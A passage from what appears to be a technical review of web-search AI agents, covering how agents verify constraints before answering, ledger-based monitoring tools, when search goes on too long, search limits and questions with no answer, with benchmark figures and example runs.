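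Tongyi had fewer premature exits than ReAct on gpt-oss-20b (33% against 55%) but more bare assertions (20% against 7%). Ko and colleagues suggest that trained agents address more constraints because they run longer, but don't necessarily find evidence for them. For example, an agent that would have ignored the constraint about the sibling now mentions it but assumes that the answer satisfies it.

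A larger model did not reliably help. Switching Search-o1 from gpt-oss-20b to gpt-oss-120b cut premature exits from 61% to 47% but raised bare assertions from 20% to 27%. With ReAct, the larger model did worse on all four patterns, even though it answered slightly more questions correctly.

Many of these failures begin when an agent settles on a candidate too early. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examined runs on 300 Korean search questions. GPT-5.5 answered 45.67% of them correctly, with at most ten searches per question. The paper describes a pattern it calls candidate capture, in which the model commits to a plausible candidate before checking every constraint and then searches only for material about that candidate. In one run, the model had to identify a television drama and then find a song from its soundtrack. It started from the clues about the song, settled on the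 wrong drama, and returned a song from that drama.

An agent can also search for every constraint and still fail to check any one candidate against all of them. Lee and colleagues describe a question about a K-pop group, with clues about a competition before its debut, its members' nationality and its albums. The model searched for each clue separately and applied the clues to different artists. It answered Winner, which did not meet the album condition. The correct answer was Ladies' Code. The Epistemic Ledger would show this failure because it has a separate entry for each candidate, so evidence about one group cannot fill a gap in another group's entry.

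In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 1,350 runs by five agents, one of them using GPT-5, into graphs that trace evidence from each query to the final answer. They then tested how well the constraints each run had covered could, on their own, separate correct runs from incorrect ones. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

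| Questions | Constraint used in any query | Constraint used in queries that support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, constraints in sequence | 0.459 | 0.764 |
| WebWalker, parallel constraints | 0.568 | 0.680 |

A monitor that ticks off constraints as they appear in queries would give almost no indication of whether the answer is right. Even tracing the queries that support the answer isn't enough, because a query can be relevant to a constraint and return evidence that the answer fails it. Sang and colleagues describe a run in which the agent settled on Bruno Mars and kept collecting material about him, although it had already retrieved facts that contradicted the question. The run still scored highly on their measures. The Epistemic Ledger would classify it as an overlooked refutation.

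### How reliable the ledger is

All these rates depend on the evaluator's list of constraints, which no person checked for each question. If the evaluator leaves out a constraint, an answer can count as verified when it isn't. If it splits one condition into several, the agent has more ways to fail. For example, if an agent leaves each constraint unsupported 10% of the time, independently, its answers would be underverified 27% of the time with three constraints, 41% with five and 57% with eight. Two evaluators could therefore report very different rates for the same runs. Verification in *PANINI-DR* (2026), a research system that verifies intermediate findings before building on them, similarly depends on the subquestions a planning model identifies.

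The evaluator can also misread evidence. In one printed example, the agent had to name the rabbi who, as of August 2024, had worked for both Keneseth Israel in Philadelphia and Beth Israel in West Hartford, Connecticut. It answered Stephen Fuchs, but the correct answer is Abraham Feldman. A search snippet mentioned Fuchs officiating at a wedding alongside the name of the Philadelphia congregation, and the evaluator accepted this as proof that he had worked there. It flagged the answer as underverified only because it marked the date condition as unmet, citing a job Fuchs took in Florida in 2024. The verdict was correct, but the Florida job has no bearing on where he had worked before.

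The instructions for marking a constraint "refuted" are ambiguous too. The evaluator can do so when a clearly targeted search finds no proof, but must leave the entry unknown if no snippet justifies a refutation. If a search for A's siblings finds nothing, the evaluator could therefore either rule A out or leave the question open. The answer is underverified either way, but the choice changes which pattern the run shows.

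Ko and colleagues compared the evaluator's verdicts with human judgments on 30 questions, half verified and half underverified, with three people judging each. Individual judgments matched the evaluator 93% of the time, and the majority judgment matched it on all 30. They chose only runs with fewer than six turns of tool use, so this is good evidence for short runs but little evidence for runs of 50 or 100 turns, where the evaluator has far more material to track. The judges also assessed only whether the answer met the constraints, so the comparison does not test the belief labels or the four patterns.

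Longer runs are probably harder to judge. Wang and colleagues tested how well language models could find errors that their experts had marked. On the harder runs, GPT-5.4 found 23% of the faulty steps when it read the whole run and listed them directly. When it first made a ledger of the agent's claims and checked the evidence for each, it still found only 36%. Finding each faulty step is harder than judging whether a final answer has support, so these figures are not a direct estimate of the Epistemic Ledger's error rate.

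### LiveLedger

The Epistemic Ledger diagnoses a run after it ends. LiveLedger, from the same paper, shows the agent a ledger during the run. After each search, a language model reads the results and updates the evidence value for every candidate and constraint. The harness then adds the updated ledger to the agent's context before its next thought. LiveLedger doesn't record the agent's beliefs, because the agent has not yet responded to the new evidence.

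For ReAct, the same model searches and updates the ledger. It is instructed to keep searching if a constraint is unknown, drop the candidate if one is refuted, and answer only when the evidence shows that the candidate satisfies every constraint. Tongyi's training made it unreliable at updating a ledger, so gpt-oss-20b updates the ledger instead, and the harness attaches it to the search results, which Tongyi was trained to read.

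| Agent | Correct, without → with | Underverified, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% → 41.4% | 62.8% → 57.7% |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% → 50.7% | 76.3% → 49.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% → 58.9% | 52.1% → 51.4% |

For ReAct with gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose by 11.6 points, or about 25 questions. Treating the two sets of runs as independent gives a standard error of about 5 points for the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Tongyi's accuracy improved by 2.2 points, or about five questions, and its underverified rate improved by 0.7 points, or one or two questions. These changes are too small to show that LiveLedger helps Tongyi. Tongyi may have had less to gain because its training already covered long searches, or the smaller model may have kept a worse ledger. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

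The larger ReAct agent improved mainly because premature exits fell from 60% to about a third of runs and stagnation fell from 56% to about 40%. With the smaller agent, gpt-oss-20b, premature exits fell from 55% to 45%, but stagnation rose from 34% to 42%. Ko and colleagues also gave each run a single label and tracked how each question's label changed. Of the 96 questions on which the smaller agent had exited prematurely, 34 showed no failure with LiveLedger and 29 showed stagnation. The ledger apparently led the agent to detect the open constraint, but the agent often couldn't find evidence to settle it.

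With LiveLedger, the smaller agent also showed a failure on 35 of the 77 questions where it had shown none without it. Some of this change is probably random, because Ko and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes their output vary from run to run. They could have measured how much by repeating the runs without LiveLedger.

The fall in the underverified rate may be partly an artefact of the grading. In the larger ReAct setup, gpt-oss-120b searched, kept the live ledger and graded the runs afterwards. If it misread a snippet as proof during a run, it could easily make the same mistake when grading. The gain in accuracy is stronger evidence, because GPT-5 judged the answers against stored answers.

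Half of the larger agent's answers were still underverified, even though it was instructed not to answer until the evidence satisfied every constraint. LiveLedger did not block answers that broke this instruction.

### Forced extra turns

LiveLedger uses extra computation, so Ko and colleagues compared it with a simpler way of using more computation. Whenever ReAct with gpt-oss-120b tried to answer, the harness suppressed the answer and added a sentence to the model's reasoning with the instruction to wait and check whether it had verified all the constraints. The agent could then keep searching. The harness did this up to three times per run, within the same limit of 100 turns.

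Forced turns cut the underverified rate from 76.3% to 52.9%, nearly as much as LiveLedger did. But accuracy rose only from 39.1% to 41.3%, compared with 50.7% for LiveLedger. The runs were also about 27 turns longer on average. The next table divides all answers by whether they were correct and whether the evidence supported every constraint. The figures are rounded percentages of all questions.

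| Result | ReAct | With forced turns | With LiveLedger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and verified | 17 | 32 | 32 |
| Correct but underverified | 22 | 10 | 19 |
| Wrong but verified | 7 | 14 | 18 |
| Wrong and underverified | 54 | 43 | 31 |

Forced turns mostly helped the agent confirm answers that were already right. LiveLedger did not produce more answers that were both correct and verified. Its whole advantage in accuracy came from correct but underverified answers, which suggests that it helped the agent find better candidates more than it helped the agent finish checking them.

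Ko and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about how LiveLedger works from the candidates that agents considered. They divide the number of distinct active candidates in a run by the number of turns. This measure rose with LiveLedger, nearly doubling for the smaller ReAct agent, and fell with forced turns. But LiveLedger also shortened the runs and forced turns lengthened them, so the measure would have moved in the same directions even if the number of candidates had stayed the same. The shorter runs also don't necessarily use less compute, because LiveLedger calls a model to update the ledger after every search.

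The "wrong but verified" row contains many answers that may not be wrong. For LiveLedger it covers 37 answers, which Ko and colleagues reviewed using ChatGPT 5.2 and web search. They judged 24 to be correct but missing from the stored answers. Another six contained reasoning errors, such as faulty arithmetic or naming an event when the question asked for a date, and five relied on unreliable or outdated sources. The evaluator had accepted evidence that wasn't there in only two cases. Counting the 24 as correct would raise LiveLedger's accuracy to about 62%. Ko and colleagues did not review the other agents' answers this way, so the size of LiveLedger's advantage after correcting every agent's score is unknown.

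More searching also seems to help little without a better record of what remains unresolved. Lee and colleagues raised the search limit from 10 to 20 on 100 questions. Accuracy fell by 1 point for Gemma-4-31B and rose by 4 points for K-EXAONE, but both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

### Ledgers in later agents

Later systems build a similar ledger into the agent. *Dossier* (Chabra, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) labels each claim as verified by one document, corroborated by several, unverified, contradicted, or a hypothesis. A model reads the ledger, finds the gaps and runs several searches at once, each aimed at one gap. On BrowseComp-Plus, the system reached 75.1% accuracy, 23 points above ReAct, averaged over three models. The comparison doesn't isolate the ledger's effect, because the system also searches in parallel and uses a retriever trained to look for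 missing evidence. The search runs for a fixed number of rounds, so the ledger isn't used to decide when to stop.

*AREX* (2026) describes a family of agents trained to estimate how well the evidence supports each constraint, search further on the uncertain ones, and stop when the required claims have enough support. The approach is based on the observation that checking a proposed answer against one constraint at a time is usually much easier than finding an answer that meets them all. These agents clearly outperformed others of similar size.

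## Whether every constraint has to be verified

An underverified answer isn't always a mistake. About a third of Tongyi DeepResearch's correct answers were underverified, and in some of those runs the agent may already have had enough evidence. The argument that an agent must verify every constraint before answering has three premises:

1. The right answer meets every constraint in the question.
2. A candidate might fail any constraint that the agent hasn't verified.
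3. An agent should not answer while its candidate might fail a constraint.

An agent doesn't always have to verify every constraint before answering. Some questions contain errors that make the right answer fail a stated constraint. Sometimes the constraints the agent has already verified guarantee that the rest hold. Checking also takes effort, so waiting for certainty isn't always best. In the worked example, the agent does best to answer once its candidate is about 88% likely to be right.

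### Identifying subsets

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, define when some of the constraints are enough. They write training questions for search agents and want to know the least searching that each question requires. Let $C_q$ be the question's constraints and $X$ the set of possible answers. For any subset $P$ of the constraints, the answers that fit are:

$$\text{Ans}(P)=\{x\in X:\ x\text{ meets every constraint in }P\}$$

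A subset $P$ of the constraints is identifying if $\text{Ans}(P)$, the set of answers that meet every constraint in $P$, contains only the right answer. Deng and colleagues assume that exactly one answer meets the full set of constraints. If an agent verifies that its candidate meets every constraint in an identifying subset, the candidate must be the right answer, so it also meets the constraints the agent never checked.

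They use this definition in a no-guessing rule for an idealized solver that relies only on retrieved evidence. The solver may return $x$ only when its evidence verifies that $x$ satisfies every constraint in some subset $P$ with $\text{Ans}(P)=\{x\}$, so it can answer a question with ten constraints after a single search if one result confirms such a subset.

One example question asks for a mid-twentieth-century year and gives four clues. The agent first searched for only one of them, a US television network's first regular full-colour programming in the last week of June. The results pointed to 1951, and the agent went on to check the other clues. A first broadcast happens in only one year, so this clue alone could have settled the question if the source was reliable.

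In the novelist example, suppose that only four novelists meet two or more of the constraints:

| Novelist | Port city | Ship's doctor | National prize | Composer sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only B was both a ship's doctor and the sibling of a composer. An agent that has verified both facts can answer without checking B's birthplace and prize, because those checks could not change the answer.

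Two constraints can also seem to be enough when they aren't. A and B were both ship's doctors who won the prize, but if a search returns only A's biography, A appears to be the only person who meets both constraints. Verifying that A was born in a port city doesn't help, because B was too. The agent finds only one candidate whether it has verified two constraints for A or two for B.

An agent can sometimes answer without identifying the novelist. *CocoonBench* (2026), a multilingual test of search agents, requires each question's constraints to determine the requested answer, which may be a property of the target rather than the target itself. If A and B had won the same prize and the question were only which prize the novelist had won, the agent would not need to choose between them.

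Search agents do better when questions offer such shortcuts. Deng and colleagues normally write questions with vague clues, evidence scattered across sources and obscure subjects. When they removed all these controls, the solving agent's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 92.0%, and its successful runs averaged 31 searches instead of 92. These differences reflect several kinds of shortcut, including answers the model already knew. Training on the harder questions raised one model's BrowseComp score from 62.9% to 83.3%.

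### Knowing that a subset is identifying

The no-guessing rule defines a minimum amount of work, but an agent can't follow it directly. To know that $\text{Ans}(P)$ has one member, the agent would need a list of everyone who meets the constraints in $P$, and Deng and colleagues note that nobody can compute this list exactly on the open web.

Three things can partly substitute for verifying every constraint. Some constraints can fit only one answer because of what they mean, such as being the first to do something or holding an office on a given date. Others apply to a group with a complete published list, such as a film's cast, so the agent can check every member. Otherwise, the agent has to search for rival answers using the constraints without its candidate's name.

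Agents often don't rule out other candidates, even when a list is available. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a question about a starting pitcher on the 2000 US Olympic baseball team who was not born on 29 August 1977. The agent found the team, confirmed that Ben Sheets was born on another date, and correctly gave him as the answer. It had verified that Sheets met both conditions but had not ruled out the team's other pitchers.

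People who write search questions also misjudge whether a question has only one answer. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, ran several AI agents on 404 difficult candidate questions and had people check whether any different answers also fitted. It dropped 115 of them (28%) because another answer met every constraint. If the full set of constraints fails to single out one answer this often before review, an agent has little reason to trust a subset just because it looks specific.

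Some questions are built so that verifying only some of the clues can leave more than one possible answer. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film whose cast includes Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine, each described only by a role in another film. Any two of these actors share several films with different release years, but all three appear together only in *The Dark Knight Rises*. Every question in the paper's collection has three or four such clues, and every pair of clues also fits at least one rival candidate that gives a different answer. A separate agent also searches for rivals before it sees the intended answer. Three clues could still be enough to answer a four-clue question, because the requirement for a rival applies only to pairs.

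These results favour checking every constraint when that takes little work. A question's author usually intends the full set of constraints to have only one answer, and may have tested this, but nobody has tested whether the subset an agent has verified also has only one. Checking one more constraint also rules out rival answers the agent has never heard of, which may take less work than searching for them.

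Some constraints rule out far more rival candidates than others. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) split each question into checks and tested up to four candidates against all of them. In a small sample of five right and five wrong candidates per model, Gemini-3-flash marked 96.9% of the checks on right candidates as supported, but also 80.7% of those on wrong ones. At these rates, passing one typical check raises a candidate's $p$ from 0.5 to only 0.55. With GPT-5-mini, wrong candidates passed 43.3% of checks, and one pass raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.69. An agent should therefore start with the constraints that plausible rivals are likely to fail, which for novelist A means checking the sibling before the port city.

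### Constraints in the path to the answer

If verifying constraints matters, runs that use more constraints to support the answer should be right more often. Sang and colleagues tested this with their SearchAtlas graphs, whose nodes are the question, each query with its results, the final answer, and the model's prior knowledge. A link shows that one node supplied something the next one used.

How constraints are measured depends on whether they are sequential or parallel. With sequential constraints, the agent must resolve one before it can check the next, for example by finding an article, then a person named in it, then that person's co-author. The measure for these is the share of constraints that appear along the longest path of evidence leading to the answer. For parallel constraints, it is the share used in queries whose results directly support the answer.

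SearchAtlas attributes material in a query or answer to memory when it came from neither the question nor an earlier result. For sequential questions, it flags a run if such material goes directly into the answer. For parallel questions, it calculates the share of answer-supporting queries that rely on memory.

Sang and colleagues combined these measures with a measure of the evidence's shape. The evidence should form a focused chain for sequential questions and link directly to the answer for parallel ones. The table shows how well each score separated the same agent's right runs from its wrong ones, measured by AUC. DeepSearchQA is a set of questions that require collecting scattered facts.

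| Questions | Shape only | Adding constraints | Adding memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, sequential | 0.714 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
| WebWalker, parallel | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.840 |
| DeepSearchQA, sequential | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| DeepSearchQA, parallel | 0.771 | 0.830 | 0.856 |

Answers supported by more of the constraints were more often correct on all four sets. This correlation can't show that an agent needed every constraint.

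The combined score is better for choosing which answers to review than for accepting or refusing them. On BrowseComp, agents were right in 55.6% of the runs in the top third of scores and 8.4% of those in the bottom third. Accepting only the top third would still let through many wrong answers. Building each graph with GPT-5.2 also cost about $1.88, which may be more than another search would cost.

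### Constraints that no page confirms

When a search for evidence finds nothing, the candidate answer may be wrong, or the fact may not be online. In the *FineVerify* sample, GPT-5-mini found no clear evidence in 51.7% of its checks on wrong candidates, compared with 5.2% on right ones. It found contradictions in only 5.0% of the checks on wrong candidates. An agent that keeps a candidate until something refutes it will therefore keep many wrong ones.

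Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens when missing evidence counts as support. They scored each candidate answer by the share of checks it passed and chose the one with the highest score. With GPT-5-mini, this gave 60.5% accuracy on 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Counting "not found" as a pass lowered accuracy to 50.5%, one point above the 49.5% from a single run without selection.

Those questions come with a collection of documents chosen to contain the evidence. Failing to find evidence counts much less against an answer when no page would state the fact even if it were true. *BrowseComp-Plus* removed 42 BrowseComp questions because they required distances from Google Maps, which documents rarely give. An agent would need a map tool, not just document search, to check these constraints.

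Other facts are public but not stated in any single source. Deng and colleagues build constraints such as an advisor being a certain number of years older than a student, which an agent can confirm by finding both birth years and subtracting. A monitor that looks for one sentence stating the age difference would wrongly treat the constraint as unconfirmed.

Comparing candidates helps when a constraint can't be checked for any of them, because the missing evidence lowers all their scores equally and doesn't change which one ranks highest. A gate that requires evidence for every constraint would reject them all.

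### Vague and mistaken constraints

A vaguely worded question can have several right answers. One BrowseComp question asks for an actor who "went to a school" founded between 1940 and 1950, and gives date ranges for events such as the actor's birth and marriage. The stored answer is Rishi Kapoor, but Chen and colleagues found that Matthew Modine also fits, because he attended an acting studio founded in 1949. An agent that answered Modine would be marked wrong even if it had verified every constraint.

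Other questions contain false statements. One BrowseComp-Plus question describes the author of an article about an animated film as a winner of the AIA Henry Adams Medal, an architecture award. The author and the medallist are different people with the same name. An agent that required every constraint to hold would have rejected the stored answer.

Still, when evidence contradicts a constraint, the candidate is usually more likely to be wrong than the question. Zhao and colleagues found errors in 10 of their 200 questions, whereas GPT-5-mini's answers from a single run were wrong about half the time. The agent should suspect the question only if the other constraints strongly favour the candidate and a search for other candidates finds nothing better. People's own questions may contain more errors than benchmark questions, which reviewers have checked.

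A user can often resolve the problem, but agents rarely ask. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 211 questions with 463 deliberate flaws (an average of 2.2 per question), such as descriptions that fit several people and false statements. Agents could ask a simulated user for clarification. The best model answered 43.1% correctly and asked only 0.84 times per question on average. Across ten models, a prompt warning of possible ambiguity raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. Agents that kept searching instead of asking often did worse than agents that guessed.

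*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) notes that agents in this test detected false statements more easily than descriptions that fit several people. This is probably because a search can turn up evidence against a false statement, while a vague description returns a plausible match.

### Answers known from memory

A model may be able to answer a question before it searches. One of Deng and colleagues' questions mentions both a Roman conqueror who crossed a boundary river and a later naval battle that led to a queen's death. The agent proposed Cleopatra before its first search, then used her name in a query.

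On some question sets, a model often names the right answer before any search result contains it. Deng and colleagues tested seven sets and found that one Qwen model did this in 2% to 32% of its successful runs, depending on the set. These figures leave out runs in which the model remembered a wrong answer and stuck to it, so they don't measure how reliable its memory is.

The evidence from SearchAtlas is also mixed. On BrowseComp and WebWalker, correct runs tended to rely less on memory. On the parallel DeepSearchQA questions, the memory measure alone had an AUC of 0.305, meaning correct runs tended to rely more on memory, but this result covers only 25 questions.

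A model's memory can be a good source of candidate answers, but the model may have learned the fact from an outdated or mistaken page. A single search can catch many of these errors if it checks a constraint that other candidates would fail.

### Long reports

A request for a long report has no single right answer, so no subset of its constraints can identify one. A request for a report on the health effects of shift work, for example, doesn't specify which illnesses, countries or years to include. An agent can support every sentence it writes and still omit something the user needed. *FineVerify* and SearchAtlas were both tested only on questions with definite answers.

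The agent can reduce this problem by asking what to include or by stating its assumptions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of vague requests to research agents, classifies responses by whether the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on underspecified tasks, advises users to state constraints in advance and, if cost matters, to give a rule for when to stop searching. It did not test whether this advice improves results.

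### What a monitor can require

A monitor that required evidence for every constraint would block some good answers indefinitely. What it can reasonably require depends on why a constraint is still open:

| Situation | Reasonable requirement before answering |
|---|---|
| The agent can check the constraint cheaply | Evidence that the candidate meets it |
| The verified constraints seem to fit only one candidate | A complete list, a constraint that only one answer can meet, or a search for rivals |
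| No available source would state the fact | A targeted search, then an answer that names the unconfirmed constraint |
| The wording has several meanings | A question to the user, or a stated interpretation |
| Evidence contradicts the constraint | A search for a better candidate, then an answer that reports the conflict if none turns up |
| The candidate came from memory | Retrieved evidence, as for any other candidate |
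| The user wants a long report | A stated scope and a source for each factual claim |

To apply these requirements, the monitor needs to record why a constraint is unknown. The agent may never have searched for it, may have searched and found nothing, or may lack a tool that could find it. Searching is an obvious remedy only in the first case.

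## Search that goes on too long

Over-search has at least three causes, and the runs can look much the same from outside:

- The agent already has the evidence it needs. It has confirmed all four facts about novelist B and keeps reading reviews of B's books.
- The evidence exists, but the agent's queries miss it. It keeps searching for ship's doctors when the page about B uses the words "naval surgeon".
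- The evidence doesn't exist. No novelist meets all four constraints, or the question asks for something nobody knows.

An agent should answer once it has complete evidence, change its queries if they keep failing to find what it needs, and say so if the question has no answer. A limit on searches stops the agent in all three cases, but it leads to a good answer only if the agent already has the evidence.

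An agent often can't tell beforehand whether a search will be wasted. *Search Wisely* (2025) counts a search as over-search if the model could have reached the same intermediate answer from memory and its earlier results. By this definition, a check that confirms what the agent already believed is over-search, even though it may have been worth doing, since the agent couldn't have known the result in advance.

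### When the evidence arrives

Liu and Zhu measured how much searching brings in new evidence, using the human relevance labels on the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. They divided each run into episodes, each consisting of one search and any pages the agent opened before the next. If $R_k$ is the set of labelled evidence documents that appear in episode $k$, the new evidence in that episode is:

$$\Delta_k=R_k\setminus(R_1\cup\cdots\cup R_{k-1})$$

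An episode is productive if it adds new evidence, redundant if it returns only evidence documents the agent has already seen, and unproductive if it returns none. Depending on the agent, between 77.5% and 93.6% of episodes added no new evidence, and most of these were unproductive rather than redundant. The median question had only two or three productive episodes, and about half of the evidence that agents found in their first 25 episodes came in the first five.

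These figures probably overstate the waste, because a page that rules out a wrong candidate may not be labeled as relevant to the question. The search that ruled out novelist A, for example, could count as unproductive.

More searching did not go with better results across the six agents:

| Agent | Correct | Gold documents found | Median searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |
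| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |

Across six agents, accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the share of evidence documents an agent found within 25 episodes, and at only 0.16 with the amount of text in its context at the end. Six agents are too few for either correlation to mean much on its own. Comparing agents on the same question gives stronger evidence. On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document, which contains enough to derive the answer, and others didn't. Agents that found one were right 73.8% of the time. Those that didn't were right 2.2% of the time, which also shows that agents rarely got these questions right from memory.

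### Why wrong runs are longer

For every agent, wrong runs were on average 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as right ones. Other tests show the same pattern. Lee and colleagues found that nine of ten models used more searches on the Korean questions they got wrong. The exception, A.X-4.0, averaged fewer than two searches on its wrong answers and seems to have given up early. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a paper on training an open model, reports BrowseComp accuracy of 88% for runs that ended within 25 iterations, 64% for those that took 25 to 50, and below 30% for longer ones.

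A hard question can make a run both long and wrong, so these figures don't show that long searches cause wrong answers. Liu and Zhu found that the last productive episode came only 0.6 to 6.7 episodes later in wrong runs than in right ones, but wrong runs then continued for three to six times as many episodes. Between 48% and 64% of wrong runs never found a gold document. The agent kept searching because it still had no answer, which Liu and Zhu describe as "rational continuation under failed retrieval".

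Continuing to search makes sense while there is a fair chance of finding the answer, but that chance falls quickly. After 25 episodes, the share of questions for which an agent had found a gold document was within 4 to 10 percentage points of its final level, and after 40 it was within 1 to 5 points. If an agent has found nothing by then, more searches of the same kind are unlikely to help.

### Retrieval gaps and utilization gaps

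Liu and Zhu divide failed runs, including those that ended without an answer, into two groups. A run has a retrieval gap if the agent never found a gold document, and a utilization gap if it found at least one. Better queries might fix a retrieval gap, while a utilization gap usually calls for better reasoning or checking.

Retrieval gaps accounted for 51.6% to 64.1% of failures for five agents and 48.0% for Kimi K2.6. In most of these cases, the agent hadn't found even a loosely relevant document. All six agents used the same search engine, yet the share of gold documents they found ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%, so much of the difference must come from their queries.

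In one example, the agent had to identify the author of a 2020 article before it could find the answer. GLM 5.1 did this and answered correctly after 37 searches. Kimi K2.6 instead guessed at the final answer, with ideas such as "Animal Crossing" and "patience", and ran 90 searches without finding the author. Because 54 of its queries took a new direction, a monitor looking for repeated queries would have missed the problem. Repetition was rare in general. gpt-oss-120b repeated a query almost word for word on 5.0% of its moves, and the other agents on 1.5% or fewer. Controllers that track new documents use a more direct signal than repeated queries.

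In many utilization gaps, the agent keeps searching after it has found the evidence. Once an agent had found its first gold document, 58% to 74% of its later episodes added nothing new. Tongyi DeepResearch often filled its context window this way and never answered. A stopping rule might have helped in some of these runs. But the questions were also harder than average, and the other agents scored between 10.5% and 59.0% on them.

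Other utilization gaps have little to do with stopping. An agent may have found only some of the gold documents it needed. Judging by text similarity to the stored answer, 18% to 20% of the wrong answers from Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.5 differed from it mainly in formatting. Some questions are hard even with the evidence supplied. When Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o the labelled evidence directly, it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly.

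### What a search limit would cost

Liu and Zhu also estimated how much accuracy agents would keep under a limit on episodes. They assumed a correct run would still be correct if it had found its first gold document before the limit or had never found one. Each agent would keep 86% to 92% of its accuracy with a limit of 20 episodes, and 97% to nearly 100% with a limit of 40. An agent that scores 70% without a limit would therefore score about 60% to 65% with a limit of 20. Judging by the medians above, most of the savings would come from the longest runs.

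The estimate assumes that an agent stopped at the limit would give the same answer as after the full run. A real limit could reduce accuracy by more than estimated, because an agent that finds a gold document in episode 18 may still need to connect it with other evidence.

The estimate also has an error in the other direction, because it counts only runs that ended correctly and so misses right answers that an agent found and then lost. *KnowGPO* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a word quoted in an article about depictions of dragons. It had found the right word, "fluffy", by step 8, but it searched for four more turns, read paraphrases containing "soften" and "satirize", and answered "softened". In an example from *MetaRAG* (2026), the first search returned enough to identify the actor Toby Kebbell, but the agent kept searching and switched to Tom Hiddleston, whom the evidence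 did not support.

Both papers propose ways to make agents stop at better times and use selected cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. It was rare in Chhikara's replayed runs.

Tests with real limits show that a tight limit can greatly reduce accuracy. OpenRouter (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, found that Claude Opus 5 scored 35.8% on BrowseComp when limited to one search turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25. More searching helped within this range, even though agents that search more aren't generally more accurate.

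*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested higher limits on questions about a structured database. Accuracy rose sharply as the limit increased from 10 to 30 tool calls, then levelled off. In one set of 148 questions, the agent ran out of calls on 62 when the limit was 10 and on three when it was 30. With the limit of 30, it took about 11 turns per question on average. The agent knew its limit from the start and was warned after using about 80% of it, so it had a chance to prepare an answer.

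A suitable limit also depends on the search tool. Liu and Zhu repeated their analysis on 200 BrowseComp questions with live web search and four of the agents. GLM 5.1 again had the best accuracy, 64.0%, and made the fewest tool calls, about 65 per question. That count is roughly three times its average on the fixed collection, so a limit of 20 would probably be much too low for the open web.

The main pattern held in this test. Accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the share of questions for which the agent gathered enough evidence, and at 0.12 with the number of calls. Retrieval gaps caused 68% to 88% of the errors. The evidence is weaker than in the main study because this test covered only four agents and used a language model instead of human labels to determine when the evidence was sufficient.

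### Questions that have no answer

Every BrowseComp question has an answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a question has none. Its test set, OverSearchQA, has nearly 1,200 questions. About half are unanswerable, and the rest are answerable and similar in length and wording.

There are three kinds of unanswerable questions. Some ask for unknown facts, such as who will win the 2030 World Cup. Some have a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Others leave out necessary context, such as what the capital of Georgia is, when Georgia could be the country or the US state. The right response is to abstain, which here includes saying "I don't know", correcting the premise or asking for clarification.

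Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without search, allowing up to ten searches per question. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. They report that the average abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. But the nine models' individual abstention rates without search average 53.6%, so the fall may be closer to 6 points than 7.

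More than half of the fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, so for most models search helped much more on answerable questions than it hurt on unanswerable ones. The larger problem is that the models attempted about half of the unanswerable questions even without search. They did worst when context was missing, abstaining 27.7% of the time without search and 22.0% with it.

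Allowing more searches made abstention somewhat worse. As the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 0 to 19, its abstention rate fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Accuracy on the answerable questions stopped improving at about seven searches.

Search results may encourage models to answer. Six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the relevant documents seemed to support an answer, but on 89% to 99% when all of them suggested that no answer existed. Documents suggesting that no answer existed made up only 13% to 22% of the results, probably because people seldom write pages about what nobody knows. The comparison doesn't prove that the documents caused the difference, since a false premise that many pages debunk may also be easier to recognize.

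### Tokens per correct response

Xie and colleagues measure efficiency with tokens per correctness, or TPC:

$$\text{TPC}=\frac{\sum_q\left(g_q+0.25\,x_q+500\,n_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question $q$, the model generates $g_q$ tokens, reads $x_q$ tokens and runs $n_q$ searches. The weights reflect typical prices. Reading a token costs a quarter as much as generating one, and a search costs as much as generating 500 tokens. Correct responses include right answers and correct abstentions.

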